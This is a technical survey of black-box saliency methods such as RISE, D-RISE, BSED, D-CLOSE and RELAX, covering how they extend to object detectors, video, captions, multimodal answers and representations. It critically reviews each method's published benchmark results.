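Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid with p = 0.5 for most of their maps. On one V100 graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. These times cover all the detections in an image, because the detections share the masks and model calls. *Using DRISE for Image Explanation*, from vision-explanation-methods, documents an implementation that also returns one map for each detection.

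With 256 cells, 5,000 masks come to about 20 per cell, compared with about 160 per cell in the original RISE experiments on ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 30 by 30 grid for some pictures, which leaves fewer than six masks per cell, and they note that these maps are speckled. The plain sum in step 4 also has the same offset and avoidable noise as the published RISE formula, so centring the scores helps here too.

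### Objects the detector missed

The target can be a box and label that the user supplies, such as those of an object the detector missed. D-RISE then shows which regions make some proposal resemble that target. Gradient methods have no output to start from in this case.

In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the D-RISE map for the backpack highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that the network uses the straps as evidence of a backpack and that the failure probably occurred later, for example when the software discarded overlapping boxes. If a map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features.

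Such a map can mislead, because the highest similarity is rarely exactly zero when there are many proposals, and stretching the heat map's contrast makes even tiny differences visible. The user should therefore check the raw similarity values. If none exceeds 0.05, the map mostly shows how unrelated boxes happen to move. The opposite problem occurs when a detector returns only its final boxes, since the score is then zero for every mask under which the object goes undetected. The method works best with access to the low-confidence proposals, which a commercial interface may not offer.

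To explain a wrong label or a badly placed box, Petsiuk and colleagues make one saliency map for the true object and one for the detector's answer, then subtract one from the other. In their examples, an umbrella's handle had stretched the predicted box, and a television's surroundings had led the detector to label it a microwave. Subtracting each map's average similarity first keeps the whole difference map from shifting towards one of the two answers.

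They also averaged the maps of all detections of a class. The average for "sink" had high values above the box, where the tap usually is, because the annotators hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink. The averages for YOLOv3 used 5,000 masks on each of 40,000 images, which is 200 million model calls. At 70 seconds per image, this takes about a month on one processor.

### How D-RISE was tested

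Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two gradient-based methods on YOLOv3's detections in the validation photographs of MS-COCO, a standard dataset with 80 classes of labelled objects.

| | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
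| **D-RISE** | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The pointing game is easy for D-RISE because the target box is part of its input. Always marking the centre of that box would score a hit nearly every time without running the detector. The result for object outlines is more informative, since the centre of a box may miss a thin or curved object.

The gradient-based methods explained only the class probability, while deletion and insertion used D-RISE's similarity score. The comparison therefore shows that class-only maps explain detections poorly, but not that D-RISE beats gradient methods designed for detectors. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares D-RISE with ODAM, a gradient method that explains individual detections. On four older detectors, ODAM beat D-RISE in the pointing game every time, for example by 0.993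 to 0.900 on Mask R-CNN. D-RISE had the better insertion score on three of the four and the better deletion score on two.

Petsiuk and colleagues also replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones, and the maps became unintelligible. This shows that the method doesn't merely trace edges in the image. But a black-box method could hardly fail this test, because the weights affect its map only through the scores, and an untrained detector's boxes are unrelated to the target.

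Their experiment with planted markers is more convincing because they knew part of the right answer in advance. They put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training photographs and another marker at the top right corner of every stop sign's, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered photographs. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 11% of its earlier level for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, so it had come to rely on the markers.

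When Petsiuk and colleagues moved the blue dot away from a hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for this false detection highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants had a conspicuous spot in the top left corner, which could have warned a developer who didn't know about the markers. But these are selected examples, and they don't count how often the maps found the dot when it was responsible for a detection. A small, brightly coloured marker is also easier to find than most biases in real data.

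The last test asked people to compare maps from YOLOv3 and from YOLOv3-Tiny, a much less accurate version. It used 242 objects that both detectors had found, so that the detections themselves would not reveal which detector was better. Of 1,210 answers from 32 online workers, 50.2% preferred the map from the better detector, 27.4% preferred the one from the weaker detector, and the rest had no preference. D-RISE maps therefore carry some information about a detector's quality, but more than a third of the answers that stated a preference favored the weaker detector. People may also prefer maps that cover the object neatly, regardless of how accurately those maps describe the detector.

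### BSED: Shapley values for detections

D-RISE, like RISE, depends on the keep probability p. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, show maps of the same detection that change considerably with p, and find that the most informative value differs between objects. Their method, the Baseline Shapley-based Explainable Detector, removes the need to choose p by averaging over K evenly spaced values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 when K = 4), which approximates the Shapley value.

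For each value of p, BSED draws N masks and averages over them. The value of pixel i is

aᵢ ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ [mean(f · Mᵢ) − mean(f) · mean(Mᵢ)] / [Z · mean(Mᵢ) · (1 − mean(Mᵢ))]

Here, f is the score of a masked image, Mᵢ is the value of the mask at the pixel, and the means run over the N masks drawn for the k-th value of p. Without Z, the fraction is the visible-minus-hidden difference. Z is the number of pixels in a cell, so dividing by it splits the cell's value equally among its pixels.

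For cells that are either on or off, the fraction is the exact difference. The published derivation presents it as an approximation that assumes the score is independent of the mask at the pixel, which would make every value in the map zero. But an earlier step counts each pair of masks twice, and the two errors cancel.

BSED also drops the cosine from the score and multiplies the IoU by the detector's confidence in the target class, because Kuroki and Yamasaki want unrelated classes to have no influence. With the cosine, reducing proposal A's probability for "horse" from 0.2 to 0 in the earlier example would raise its class similarity from 0.86 to 0.89, even though its confidence in "dog" stays the same.

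BSED used 6,000 masks for each value of p, for a total of 24,000 model calls. One map took 174 seconds, compared with 47 for D-RISE. The table shows results on a random tenth of the validation photographs, with the same score for both methods.

| | Insertion, D-RISE (higher is better) | Insertion, BSED | Deletion, D-RISE (lower is better) | Deletion, BSED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv5s, COCO** | 0.636 | 0.667 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
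| **YOLOv5s, PASCAL VOC** | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| **YOLOv3, COCO** | 0.737 | 0.770 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| **Faster R-CNN, COCO** | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.213 | 0.201 |

The gains in insertion are consistent, at about 0.03, but on COCO the gains in deletion for the two YOLO detectors could be due to chance. With a single value of p, 0.5, BSED scored 0.642 on insertion in the first row, almost the same as D-RISE. Kuroki and Yamasaki explain that the two methods then rank the pixels in the same way. The similar score supports their claim that the other values of p help, but BSED with K = 4 also made four times as many model calls, and they didn't run D-RISE with that many.

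They also tested two properties of Shapley values. One is that the values in a map should add up to the score of the intact image. For YOLOv5s on COCO, the sum differed from that score by 0.18 on average with K = 4 and by 0.51 with K = 1. Four values of p can miss much of what happens when almost all of the image is visible. If a detector needs 16 cells at once, the true Shapley value of each is 0.0625, but the average over the four values of p is 0.009.

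The other property is that a region without influence should get a value of zero. Such regions averaged 0.33 in D-RISE maps and 0.0000014 in BSED maps, but most of this difference comes from the methods' different scales. BSED divides a total of at most about 1 among an image's several hundred thousand pixels, so its average value over the whole image is only a few millionths.

The signs of the values in a BSED map can help correct a detector's errors. When YOLOv5s labelled a dog as a horse, hiding a few of the pixels with the most negative values for "dog" corrected the label. Kuroki and Yamasaki made the detector find a missed person in the same way. D-RISE maps also contain this information once the user subtracts the average.

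Shapley values for single regions can miss parts of the image that matter only together. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) notes that patches of helpful background usually have low individual values. Its method, VX-CODE, therefore also measures the interaction between pairs of patches. The interaction is negative when two patches contain nearly the same information, so the method can choose a small set of patches that don't duplicate each other.

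### One number for position and class

The similarity may fall from 0.8 to 0.4 because the box now covers the wrong area or because the detector has become unsure of the label. The map is the same in both cases, which matters for debugging because a developer would fix a misplaced box differently from a wrong label.

Chen and colleagues measured the class score and the IoU separately for Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt describes. As they removed regions from COCO photographs in the order given by D-RISE, the class score averaged 0.089 over the whole process and the IoU averaged 0.364. The detector thus often still predicts a box in roughly the right place after its confidence in the label has dropped, so the product of the two scores probably reflects the label more than the position.

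A user can get a separate map for each factor of the score without further model calls by recording the winning proposal's factors for each mask and averaging each factor separately. Kuroki and Yamasaki describe a version in which the score is the sum of the IoU and the class confidence instead of their product, so the map is exactly the sum of a position map and a class map. However, a perfectly placed box with the wrong label still gets half the maximum score in this version.

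Crowded scenes cause a different error, in which the map marks a neighbouring object as evidence. Suppose two people stand close together, their boxes have an IoU of 0.3, and we are explaining the left-hand box. When the left person is visible, the best match has a similarity of 0.9. When only the right person is visible, the best match is that person's box, with a similarity of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. When both are hidden, the score is 0. At p = 0.5, the visible-minus-hidden difference is 0.765 for the left person and 0.135 for the right. The right person therefore appears in the map as evidence for the left-hand box, although the detector would find the left person equally well alone.

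### Superpixels and small objects

SODEx (Surrogate Object Detection Explainer) turns the detector's output into a yes-or-no classification and explains it with LIME. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (*Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, 2023) criticise SODEx for showing only the most important regions of one segmentation. They also criticise D-RISE because its best grid depends on the size of the object, and a single photograph can contain objects of different sizes. On a photograph 640 pixels wide, a cell of the usual grid is 40 pixels wide, so the hot spot for a 20-pixel object can't be as small as the object.

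Their method, D-CLOSE, keeps the similarity score of D-RISE but divides the picture into superpixels at five levels, from 150 to 2,400 pieces. At each level it makes a map from 800 masks, dividing by the actual total of the mask values, and it then combines the five maps. This takes 4,000 model calls, a fifth fewer than D-RISE's 5,000. On a slower processor than Petsiuk and colleagues had used, D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object and D-RISE took 99.

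Truong and colleagues compared the two methods on COCO with the detector YOLOX and split the objects into three groups by size. All figures are percentages.

| | Small | Middle | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insertion, D-RISE** | 83.3 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| **Insertion, D-CLOSE** | 92.4 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 90.9 |
| **Deletion, D-RISE** | 2.3 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 4.3 |
| **Deletion, D-CLOSE** | 1.2 | 6.5 | 12.6 | 2.7 |
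| **Saliency inside the box, D-RISE** | 0.06 | 26.9 | 55.6 | 11.2 |
| **Saliency inside the box, D-CLOSE** | 28.3 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 35.5 |

The figure of 0.06% must be a mistake. The deletion scores imply that at least 80% of the objects are small, so the overall value can be 11.2% only if the value for small objects is about 5 to 7%. The 0.06 is probably a fraction, meaning 6%. Even so, D-RISE places most of its saliency outside small objects.

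D-RISE nevertheless gets its best deletion and insertion scores on small objects, partly because inserting a few pixels reveals a small object completely, so its insertion curve rises early. These scores are therefore a poor way to compare performance across object sizes, and they can't show whether a map extends far beyond an object's edges.

Truong and colleagues also added the parts of D-CLOSE one at a time. Superpixels alone raised the difference between insertion and deletion from 76.9 to 87.3 percentage points, and the other parts added less than one more point. The share of saliency inside the box rose only from 11.2% to 12.3% with superpixels, but reached 35.5% once they also combined the levels.

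Much of this last gain may come simply from higher contrast. D-CLOSE combines its maps by repeated multiplication, which works much like squaring them. Squaring the four-cell map from the first section would raise the share of saliency in the two relevant cells from 62.5% to 74% without changing the cells' ranking or adding any information.

For crowded scenes, Truong and colleagues show examples in which D-CLOSE gives clearly different maps for overlapping objects. They don't measure this difference, and since the method uses the same similarity score, neighbouring objects should still get false credit.

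Two other black-box methods also change only the masks. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* describes D-MFPP, which extends MFPP's superpixels at several scales to detectors. BODEM starts with large blocks and moves on to smaller regions, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors. Cooper and colleagues had earlier used the same coarse-to-fine approach for classifiers in Hierarchical Perturbation.

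### Searching for the regions that matter

Visual Precision Search, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, doesn't use random masks. It divides the picture into 100 superpixels and ranks them by a greedy search:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining superpixel to the set, and score the result.
3. Keep the superpixel that gives the highest score, and repeat until all 100 are in order.

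The score has two parts. The first is the best match, meaning the highest product of IoU and class confidence, when only the chosen regions are visible. The second is 1 minus the best match when only those regions are hidden. A set of regions that scores well is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the detection.

The search goes through 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 candidate sets, and Chen and colleagues report this as the number of inferences. But by their definition, each candidate requires one run with the set visible and one with it hidden, so the total is closer to 10,100 model calls. Using more superpixels gives better scores, but the number of calls grows with the square of the number of superpixels.

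The search was compared with D-RISE on Grounding DINO, on older detectors and on Florence-2, a model that writes out the positions of objects as text. The test data included RefCOCO, a collection of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, and LVIS, whose photographs contain rare kinds of objects.

| | Insertion, D-RISE (higher is better) | Insertion, search | Deletion, D-RISE (lower is better) | Deletion, search |
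|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounding DINO, COCO** | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| **Grounding DINO, RefCOCO** | 0.618 | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.125 |
| **Grounding DINO, LVIS** | 0.281 | 0.370 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| **Florence-2, COCO** | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| **Florence-2, RefCOCO** | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.351 | 0.116 |
| **Mask R-CNN, COCO** | 0.676 | 0.799 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| **YOLOv3, COCO** | 0.752 | 0.867 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

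The search scores best in every comparison, but the metrics favour it. Insertion averages the match as regions appear, and the search picks each region to maximise that match. When Chen and colleagues removed this part of the search's score, insertion on COCO with Grounding DINO fell from 0.546 to 0.363, below the 0.441 of D-RISE. Without the other part, deletion worsened from 0.038 to 0.080, twice that of D-RISE. These results show that a direct search finds smaller sufficient and necessary sets of regions than random masking does. D-RISE estimates a region's average effect across many contexts, and these scores don't measure how well it does so.

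Chen and colleagues also tested D-HSIC, the detector version of HSIC attribution. It did worse than D-RISE on insertion in all their tests with Grounding DINO and Florence-2, so the insertion advantage that Novello and colleagues found on YOLOv4 evidently depends on the detector.

Florence-2 gives no confidence scores, so the explanation relies on IoU alone. The large gains on the deletion metric for this model therefore concern the position of the box.

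They also tested the claim that D-RISE can explain missed objects. They revealed the regions of an image in the order given by the saliency map for the true object, and counted how often the detector correctly found the object at some point. For missed objects in COCO, it did so in 27% of cases with D-RISE and 41% with the search. For mislabeled objects, the rates were 50% and 70%. In these cases the image contained enough evidence for a correct detection, but other regions, such as a corkboard in the background, had interfered.

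Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score if each region adds less when more regions are already visible. Chen and colleagues prove this property by assuming that every added region helps, but the property doesn't hold in general. For example, if a detector needs three regions at once, the first raises the score by 1 because hiding it prevents the detection. The second adds nothing, and the third adds another 1 because the detector now works with only these three visible.

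Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the search needs. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports maps nearly identical to those of Visual Precision Search with far fewer model calls. *PhaseWin* (2026) repeats the comparison on Florence-2, where its insertion scores were 0.762 on COCO and 0.831 on RefCOCO, against 0.768 and 0.830 for the full greedy search. PhaseWin was also more faithful than RISE and used less computation. It saved less computation on Florence-2 than on Grounding DINO, and the paper links this to Florence-2 following the rule of diminishing gains less closely.

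*PIEDet* (2026), which proposes a detector with built-in explanations, argues that no method that explains a detection afterwards can guarantee that its maps reflect the detector's actual reasoning, because the method is separate from the detector's decision process. This is only partly true of D-RISE, whose map is an average of the detector's real responses. However, it is uncertain whether responses to masked images explain the response to the intact one.

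*PIEDet* also objects that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it means to the detector, and this applies fully to D-RISE. In the experiment with the blue dots, the detector mistook one hydrant for a bottle, and the map highlighted the hydrant's top. Petsiuk and colleagues concluded that the top looks like the top of a bottle. That interpretation is plausible, but the map would have been the same if the detector had responded to the colour.

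## Video, text and other outputs

D-RISE differs from RISE mainly in its score, which measures how well the detector's best proposal matches a target. Changing the score in this way makes random masking work for almost any model:

1. Choose what to hide and what to put in its place.
2. Choose one number that measures how much of the original output survives.
3. Average that number over the masks that leave each part of the input visible.

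Step 3 is the same for every model, and the earlier results on noise, centring and the keep probability carry over because they don't depend on where the score comes from. The difficulties are in the first two steps. In a video, hidden regions can look like movement. When a model writes text, it isn't obvious which number to average.

### Extending the grid to time

A video classifier takes a clip, often 8 or 16 frames sampled from a longer video, and gives a probability to each of a list of actions, such as "playing flute". Petsiuk and colleagues left video to future work. Anyone who extends RISE to video has to decide how the masks behave over time:

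- **The same mask on every frame.** The grid still has 49 cells. The map shows where the evidence is but not when it appears.
- **A fresh mask for each frame.** With 8 frames, the grid has 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 cells, and the map has a value for every place at every moment.
- **Blocks in space and time.** Each cell covers a square of the picture for several successive frames. Four time steps give 4 × 7 × 7 = 196 cells.

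*Adapting Visualization Techniques for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2024) mentions a RISE-Video that hides regions, entire frames or both. Each hidden patch can also follow the object beneath it, using optical flow, an estimate of how every pixel moves between frames. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, point out that this fails when the video cuts to another scene or an object enters late. A patch that follows an object through the whole clip also can't show when the object matters.

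Adding cells means more masks are needed for the same relative error. The noise in one cell's value depends on the number of masks, not the number of cells, but more cells divide the same evidence into smaller parts. If the score is a sum of separate effects, the relative error with 8,000 masks and centred scores rises from 0.006 for 49 cells to 0.049 for 392. Getting back to 0.006 would take about 65,000 masks, and each model call processes eight frames instead of one picture.

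Neighbouring frames also show nearly the same thing, so evidence hidden in one frame is often visible in the next. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, searched for small sets of frames that keep the classifier's probability within 10% of its original value when copies of those frames replace all the others. For one network trained on UCF101, a collection of YouTube clips of 101 actions, these sets averaged 1.1 of the 16 frames.

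This redundancy is a problem for RISE. If any one of 16 frames were enough for the classifier, and each frame were kept with probability p = 0.5, the score would change only when a mask hid every frame, which happens once in 65,536 masks. The map would be flat, as it was for the photograph of several goldfish. At p = 0.1, about 19% of the masks hide every frame, so the scores vary enough to be informative.

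### When hidden regions look like motion

Video classifiers detect movement from changes between frames, so if a cell is grey in one frame and visible in the next, the classifier may respond as if something had moved. With a fresh mask for each frame and p = 0.5, each cell switches between hidden and visible 3.5 times in 8 frames on average. If the frames are divided into four blocks that each share a mask, the average falls to 1.5. Using the same mask on every frame removes the switching, but a moving object still seems to vanish when it passes into a hidden cell.

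The fill matters for the same reason. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that filling regions with black disturbed the video so much that the networks couldn't identify the class, whichever regions were hidden. They filled the regions with a blurred copy of the video instead and softened the edges of the masks. But heavy blur can hide a hand's fingers without hiding its movement, so it may leave much of the evidence in place when the action is recognisable from coarse movement.

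If the masks hide whole frames, one can replace each hidden frame with a copy of a neighbouring one, which removes the movement without adding flicker. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) argue for this fill by ruling out the alternatives. Black or average frames are unlike anything in the training data, shuffled frames create movements that never happened, and blended frames contain ghost images.

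Wijayasingha measured how five fills change the classifier's probabilities. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after filling, multiplied by 10,000. It is zero if the probabilities don't change. The networks are MC3-18, a small convolutional network, and V-JEPA 2, a large transformer tested on Something-Something v2, whose action classes, such as pushing something from left to right, depend on movement and order.

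| Replacement for a hidden frame | MC3-18, UCF101 | V-JEPA 2, Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearest earlier visible frame** | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| **Nearest later visible frame** | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| **Interpolation between frames** | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| **Black** | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| **Average of the visible frames** | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Repeating a frame disturbs the output least on both datasets, but this doesn't prove that it is the best fill. A good fill should remove the evidence and change nothing else, and this comparison measures only how much the output changes. In a clip where neighbouring frames are nearly identical, a copied frame barely changes the output because it leaves most of the evidence in place.

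### Random masks on video: REVEX

Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six explanation methods to video, including RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP, and compared them with four existing video methods. Their Video RISE uses the 196-cell grid, 1,000 masks and the blurred fill. They explained the predictions of two convolutional classifiers, TANet and TPN, and one transformer, TimeSformer. They used 30 clips from each of three collections of action videos: Kinetics 400, UCF101 and ETRI-Activity3D (people's daily activities at home). All three classifiers had labelled every clip correctly.

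The table shows averages over all 90 clips for two of the networks. Saliency tubes and Grad-CAM need the activations of a convolutional network, so they don't work on TimeSformer.

| | Deletion, TANet (lower is better) | Deletion, TimeSformer | Insertion, TANet (higher is better) | Insertion, TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Video RISE** | 0.217 | 0.228 | 0.735 | 0.754 |
| **Video LIME** | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
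| **Video Kernel SHAP** | 0.217 | 0.274 | 0.718 | 0.740 |
| **Saliency tubes** | 0.219 | – | 0.717 | – |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.318 | – | 0.642 | – |

LIME did best on both scores for all three networks. On TPN, RISE had the lowest insertion score of these five methods, at 0.670 against 0.765 for LIME. Here LIME hides superpixels that span several frames, while RISE hides blocks, and LIME fits a linear model to the scores instead of averaging them. The experiment can't show which difference matters more.

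Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest fitting LIME's linear model to the scores from RISE's grid masks, which would help answer this. The regression probably matters a great deal, because Video RISE has only about five masks per cell. Much of its error is therefore likely to be random error, which regression removed in the tests of Kernel Banzhaf.

RISE was far ahead on a third measure, the average drop. This test blurs parts of the video more strongly where the map has lower values, and records how much the score falls. With RISE maps, the score fell by 3.1% on TANet, 6.1% on TPN and 0.8% on TimeSformer, compared with 20.5%, 31.9% and 11.2% with LIME maps. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that the measure favours sparse maps because they cause less blurring.

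The opposite seems more likely. A uniform map would leave the whole video sharp and get a perfect score, although it explains nothing. RISE maps are closer to uniform than most because of their offset, which gives the irrelevant cells of the four-cell image 60% of the highest value. If the test divides each map by its maximum without first subtracting its minimum, this offset alone could explain the result.

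The pointing game used only the 30 clips from UCF101, which come with boxes around the people. RISE hit the box in 12 clips for TANet and in 10 for each of the other two networks. One clip changes a score by 3.3 percentage points, so most differences between the methods could be due to chance. The boxes also don't always contain the evidence. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods marked the wicket, which is outside the bowler's box.

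*BOREx*, which refines an existing map, could start from a cheap Video RISE map.

### Separating where from when

A single map over space and time mixes two kinds of evidence. Vasu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that recognises "put down plate". The classifier may have recognised the plate and guessed the action, or recognised the downward movement and guessed the object. In the first case it would fail when, for example, a hand covers the plate, and in the second when somebody puts down something else.

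The method finds two masks for each clip. One marks the pixels that support the noun and blurs the rest. The other marks the frames that support the verb and replaces the rest with copies of the nearest marked frame. It adjusts both masks over 500 steps using the classifier's gradients, so unlike RISE, it isn't a black-box method and doesn't use random sampling.

On EPIC-Kitchens-55, a collection of videos filmed by people as they cook, the masks for TSM, a convolutional network, kept about 10% of the pixels and 25% of the frames. Removing the marked frames changed the predicted verb in 62% of clips, compared with 20% and 21% for two older methods that Vasu and colleagues had extended with a frame mask. However, keeping only the marked frames preserved the prediction in just 13% of clips on Something-Something v2.

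Separate masks also don't guarantee separate explanations. Vasu and colleagues measured the gradients and found that the noun influenced the frame mask about as strongly as the verb did. But the frame masks did reveal a possible fault in a classifier trained on another cooking dataset. For the verb "wash", the mask kept less than one frame out of eight on average, yet the classifier stayed about 90% confident, so the classifier may recognise washing from a still picture of a sink.

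Random masking can use this idea without gradients. A mask could have one 7 by 7 grid for the whole clip and one switch for each of the 8 frames, which makes 57 switches instead of 392. If the classifier returns a noun and a verb, the user can record both scores for every mask and average the masks separately for each score, which requires no extra model calls. Each score then has its own saliency map over locations and saliency profile over frames.

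Such a map can't show a place that matters only at one moment. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report a similar limit for an earlier version of LIME that explained space and time separately and then merged the results. That version was faster, but its explanations got worse when the videos changed more over time.

### A map for each word of a caption

Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to a model that writes captions for photographs. Such a model produces a caption one word at a time, and at each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The score for the k-th word is the probability of that word, given the image and the words before it:

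f(I, s, wₖ) = P[wₖ | I, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁]

Here, s is the partial sentence w₁, …, wₖ₋₁. RISE masks the image, leaves the partial sentence unchanged, and averages as usual. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", Petsiuk and colleagues show one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". They also made a map for "white", which wasn't in the caption, since the user can supply any sentence. These maps are illustrations, and the paper gives no scores for them.

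All the words of a sentence can share the same masks, because the model computes the probability of each word in turn. But some words hardly depend on the image. After "A horse and carriage on a city", the word "street" is likely whatever the photograph shows, so its score is high under every mask and its RISE map would have high values everywhere. Subtracting the average score brings these values close to zero, which correctly shows that the model predicted the word mostly from the preceding words.

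### Answers with many tokens

Multimodal language models answer questions about images or videos in free text. An answer can run to hundreds of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the user has to combine their probabilities into one score. The simplest choice is the probability of the whole original answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. This works badly for long answers. If a mask lowers the probability of each of 20 tokens from 0.9 to 0.8, the product falls from 0.12 to 0.012. A few masks that leave nearly everything visible then determine most of the map.

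The logarithm of this probability is a better score, because it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The map for the answer is then exactly the sum of the maps for its tokens, and a user can also map a single phrase. Centring is essential with log-probabilities, though. If an answer has a log-probability of −14 under every mask, the image has no effect on it, but with 4,000 masks and p = 0.5 the published RISE formula would still give each cell a typical error of 0.22.

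For multiple-choice questions, *Lost in Adaptation* (2026) uses the margin between the raw outputs for the chosen option and its strongest rival. The margin can still change substantially when the probability is so close to 1 that it barely moves. With two options, a fall in the margin from 10 to 6 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.998. If the margin is used to score random masks, the rival should stay the same for every mask. Otherwise the map mixes different comparisons, for example why the model chose A over B and why it chose A over C.

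*Lost in Adaptation* attributes the margin to video frames using gradients, so it needs access to the model. In one of its examples, a question about a short mystery film, the model relied on a phone call scene and wrongly concluded that the victim had died because help came late.

*Video-KTR* (2026) finds which tokens in a model's answer depend on the video. It measures how much the model's raw output for each token shifts when the video is masked, and again when the frames are shuffled. Tokens that shift under masking depend on what the video shows, and those that shift under shuffling depend on the order of events. *Video-KTR* uses the results to choose which tokens to update in training. A RISE user could also use them to choose which words of a long answer to make saliency maps for.

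Saliency maps can also come from attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine its tokens. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) explains judgements about faces in videos by giving the most important moment, a map of the important regions and a decision on whether the evidence was necessary. It takes the region map from the model's attention, which a black-box user can't see.

A user who sees only the text of the answers can have the model answer again for each masked input and score how similar each new answer is to the original. D-RISE does the same with boxes instead of sentences. The similarity measure must treat a paraphrase as the same answer. If the model samples its words at random, its answers vary even when the mask stays the same, which adds noise to the map.

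### Explaining a representation: RELAX

Some networks turn an image into a representation, a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers that other programs use to group or search images. No single number has a meaning that a user would want explained, so RELAX, by Wickstrøm and colleagues, scores a masked image by how similar its representation is to that of the intact image.

If h is the representation of the intact image and h̄ that of the masked one, the score is their cosine similarity:

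s(h, h̄) = (h · h̄) / (‖h‖ ‖h̄‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their Euclidean lengths. If h is (3, 4) and h̄ is (3, 0), the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If h̄ is (6, 8), the similarity is 1, because the lists point in the same direction. Multiplying every number in a list by the same positive factor therefore doesn't change the score.

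Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the cosine because earlier research had found that most of the meaning in a network's representations is in their direction, and because it has no settings to tune. Many networks that learn without labels also use it in training. The rest of the formula is the same as RISE's, without the division by p.

Gradient methods would produce a blank map for this score, because the similarity of the intact image to itself is 1, the highest possible value, and the gradient there is zero. For their comparison, Wickstrøm and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of all the numbers in the representation. Positive and negative gradients can cancel in this average, so these baselines are weak.

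The RELAX paper tested three versions of ResNet50, one trained with labels and two trained without (SimCLR and SwAV), on 1,000 random images from each dataset. RELAX used a 7 by 7 grid and 3,000 masks. The table compares RELAX with the best of three gradient methods.

| | Pointing game, PASCAL VOC: RELAX | Best gradient method | Pointing game, COCO: RELAX | Best gradient method | Faithfulness: RELAX | Best gradient method |
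|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained with labels** | 72.6% | 67.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| **SimCLR** | 68.7% | 60.1% | 85.2% | 75.9% | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| **SwAV** | 67.8% | 60.0% | 84.7% | 76.4% | 21.3 | 14.6 |

RELAX scores best in every comparison, but both measures are indirect. A representation has no target class, so any labelled object counts as a hit in the pointing game. This makes crowded images easy, which probably explains why scores are higher on COCO than on PASCAL VOC. COCO is much harder for classifiers, which have to find one particular kind of object. The faithfulness score measures how the output of AlexNet, a separate classifier, changes when pixels are removed, so it doesn't test the network that the map explains.

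Wickstrøm and colleagues also asked 13 people to choose the best explanation for each of 10 images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, its variant U-RELAX received 29, and the three gradient methods received 21 in total. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered the object to maps that traced its edges. That preference favours any method with smooth masks, whether or not its maps are accurate.

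The maps can still reveal differences between networks that comparing their accuracy would miss. In a photograph of two birds, the map for SimCLR gave little weight to the bird in the background, while the maps for the other two networks highlighted both.

The reference h can also be the representation of a second image instead of that of the intact first image. The map then shows which parts of the first image make the two similar, which a user of an image search would want to know.

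### Time series, sound and text

*TimeREISE* (2022) adapts RISE to classifiers of time series, such as recordings from several sensors. Each mask cell covers a stretch of time within one channel, so the map can show which sensor mattered and when. TimeREISE divides each point's total score by the number of times that point was visible, which avoids the counting noise of the published RISE formula.

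*TimeREISE* also uses several mask densities and adds up the resulting maps, so the user doesn't have to guess how much of the series is relevant. BSED combines several values of p too. If the maps in *TimeREISE* are plain visible means, their sum doesn't weight the densities equally. A visible mean contains the visible-minus-hidden difference multiplied by 1 − p, so this difference counts nine times as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. Dividing each map by 1 − p before adding them would correct this. For models that forecast instead of classifying, the score can be the forecast value itself, as in the weather maps of Koprolin and colleagues.

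RISE needs little adaptation for sound if the classifier works on a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Hiding a cell then silences one band of frequencies for a moment. If the masks are applied to the raw recording instead, soft edges matter, because a sudden cut to silence produces a click that the classifier may react to.

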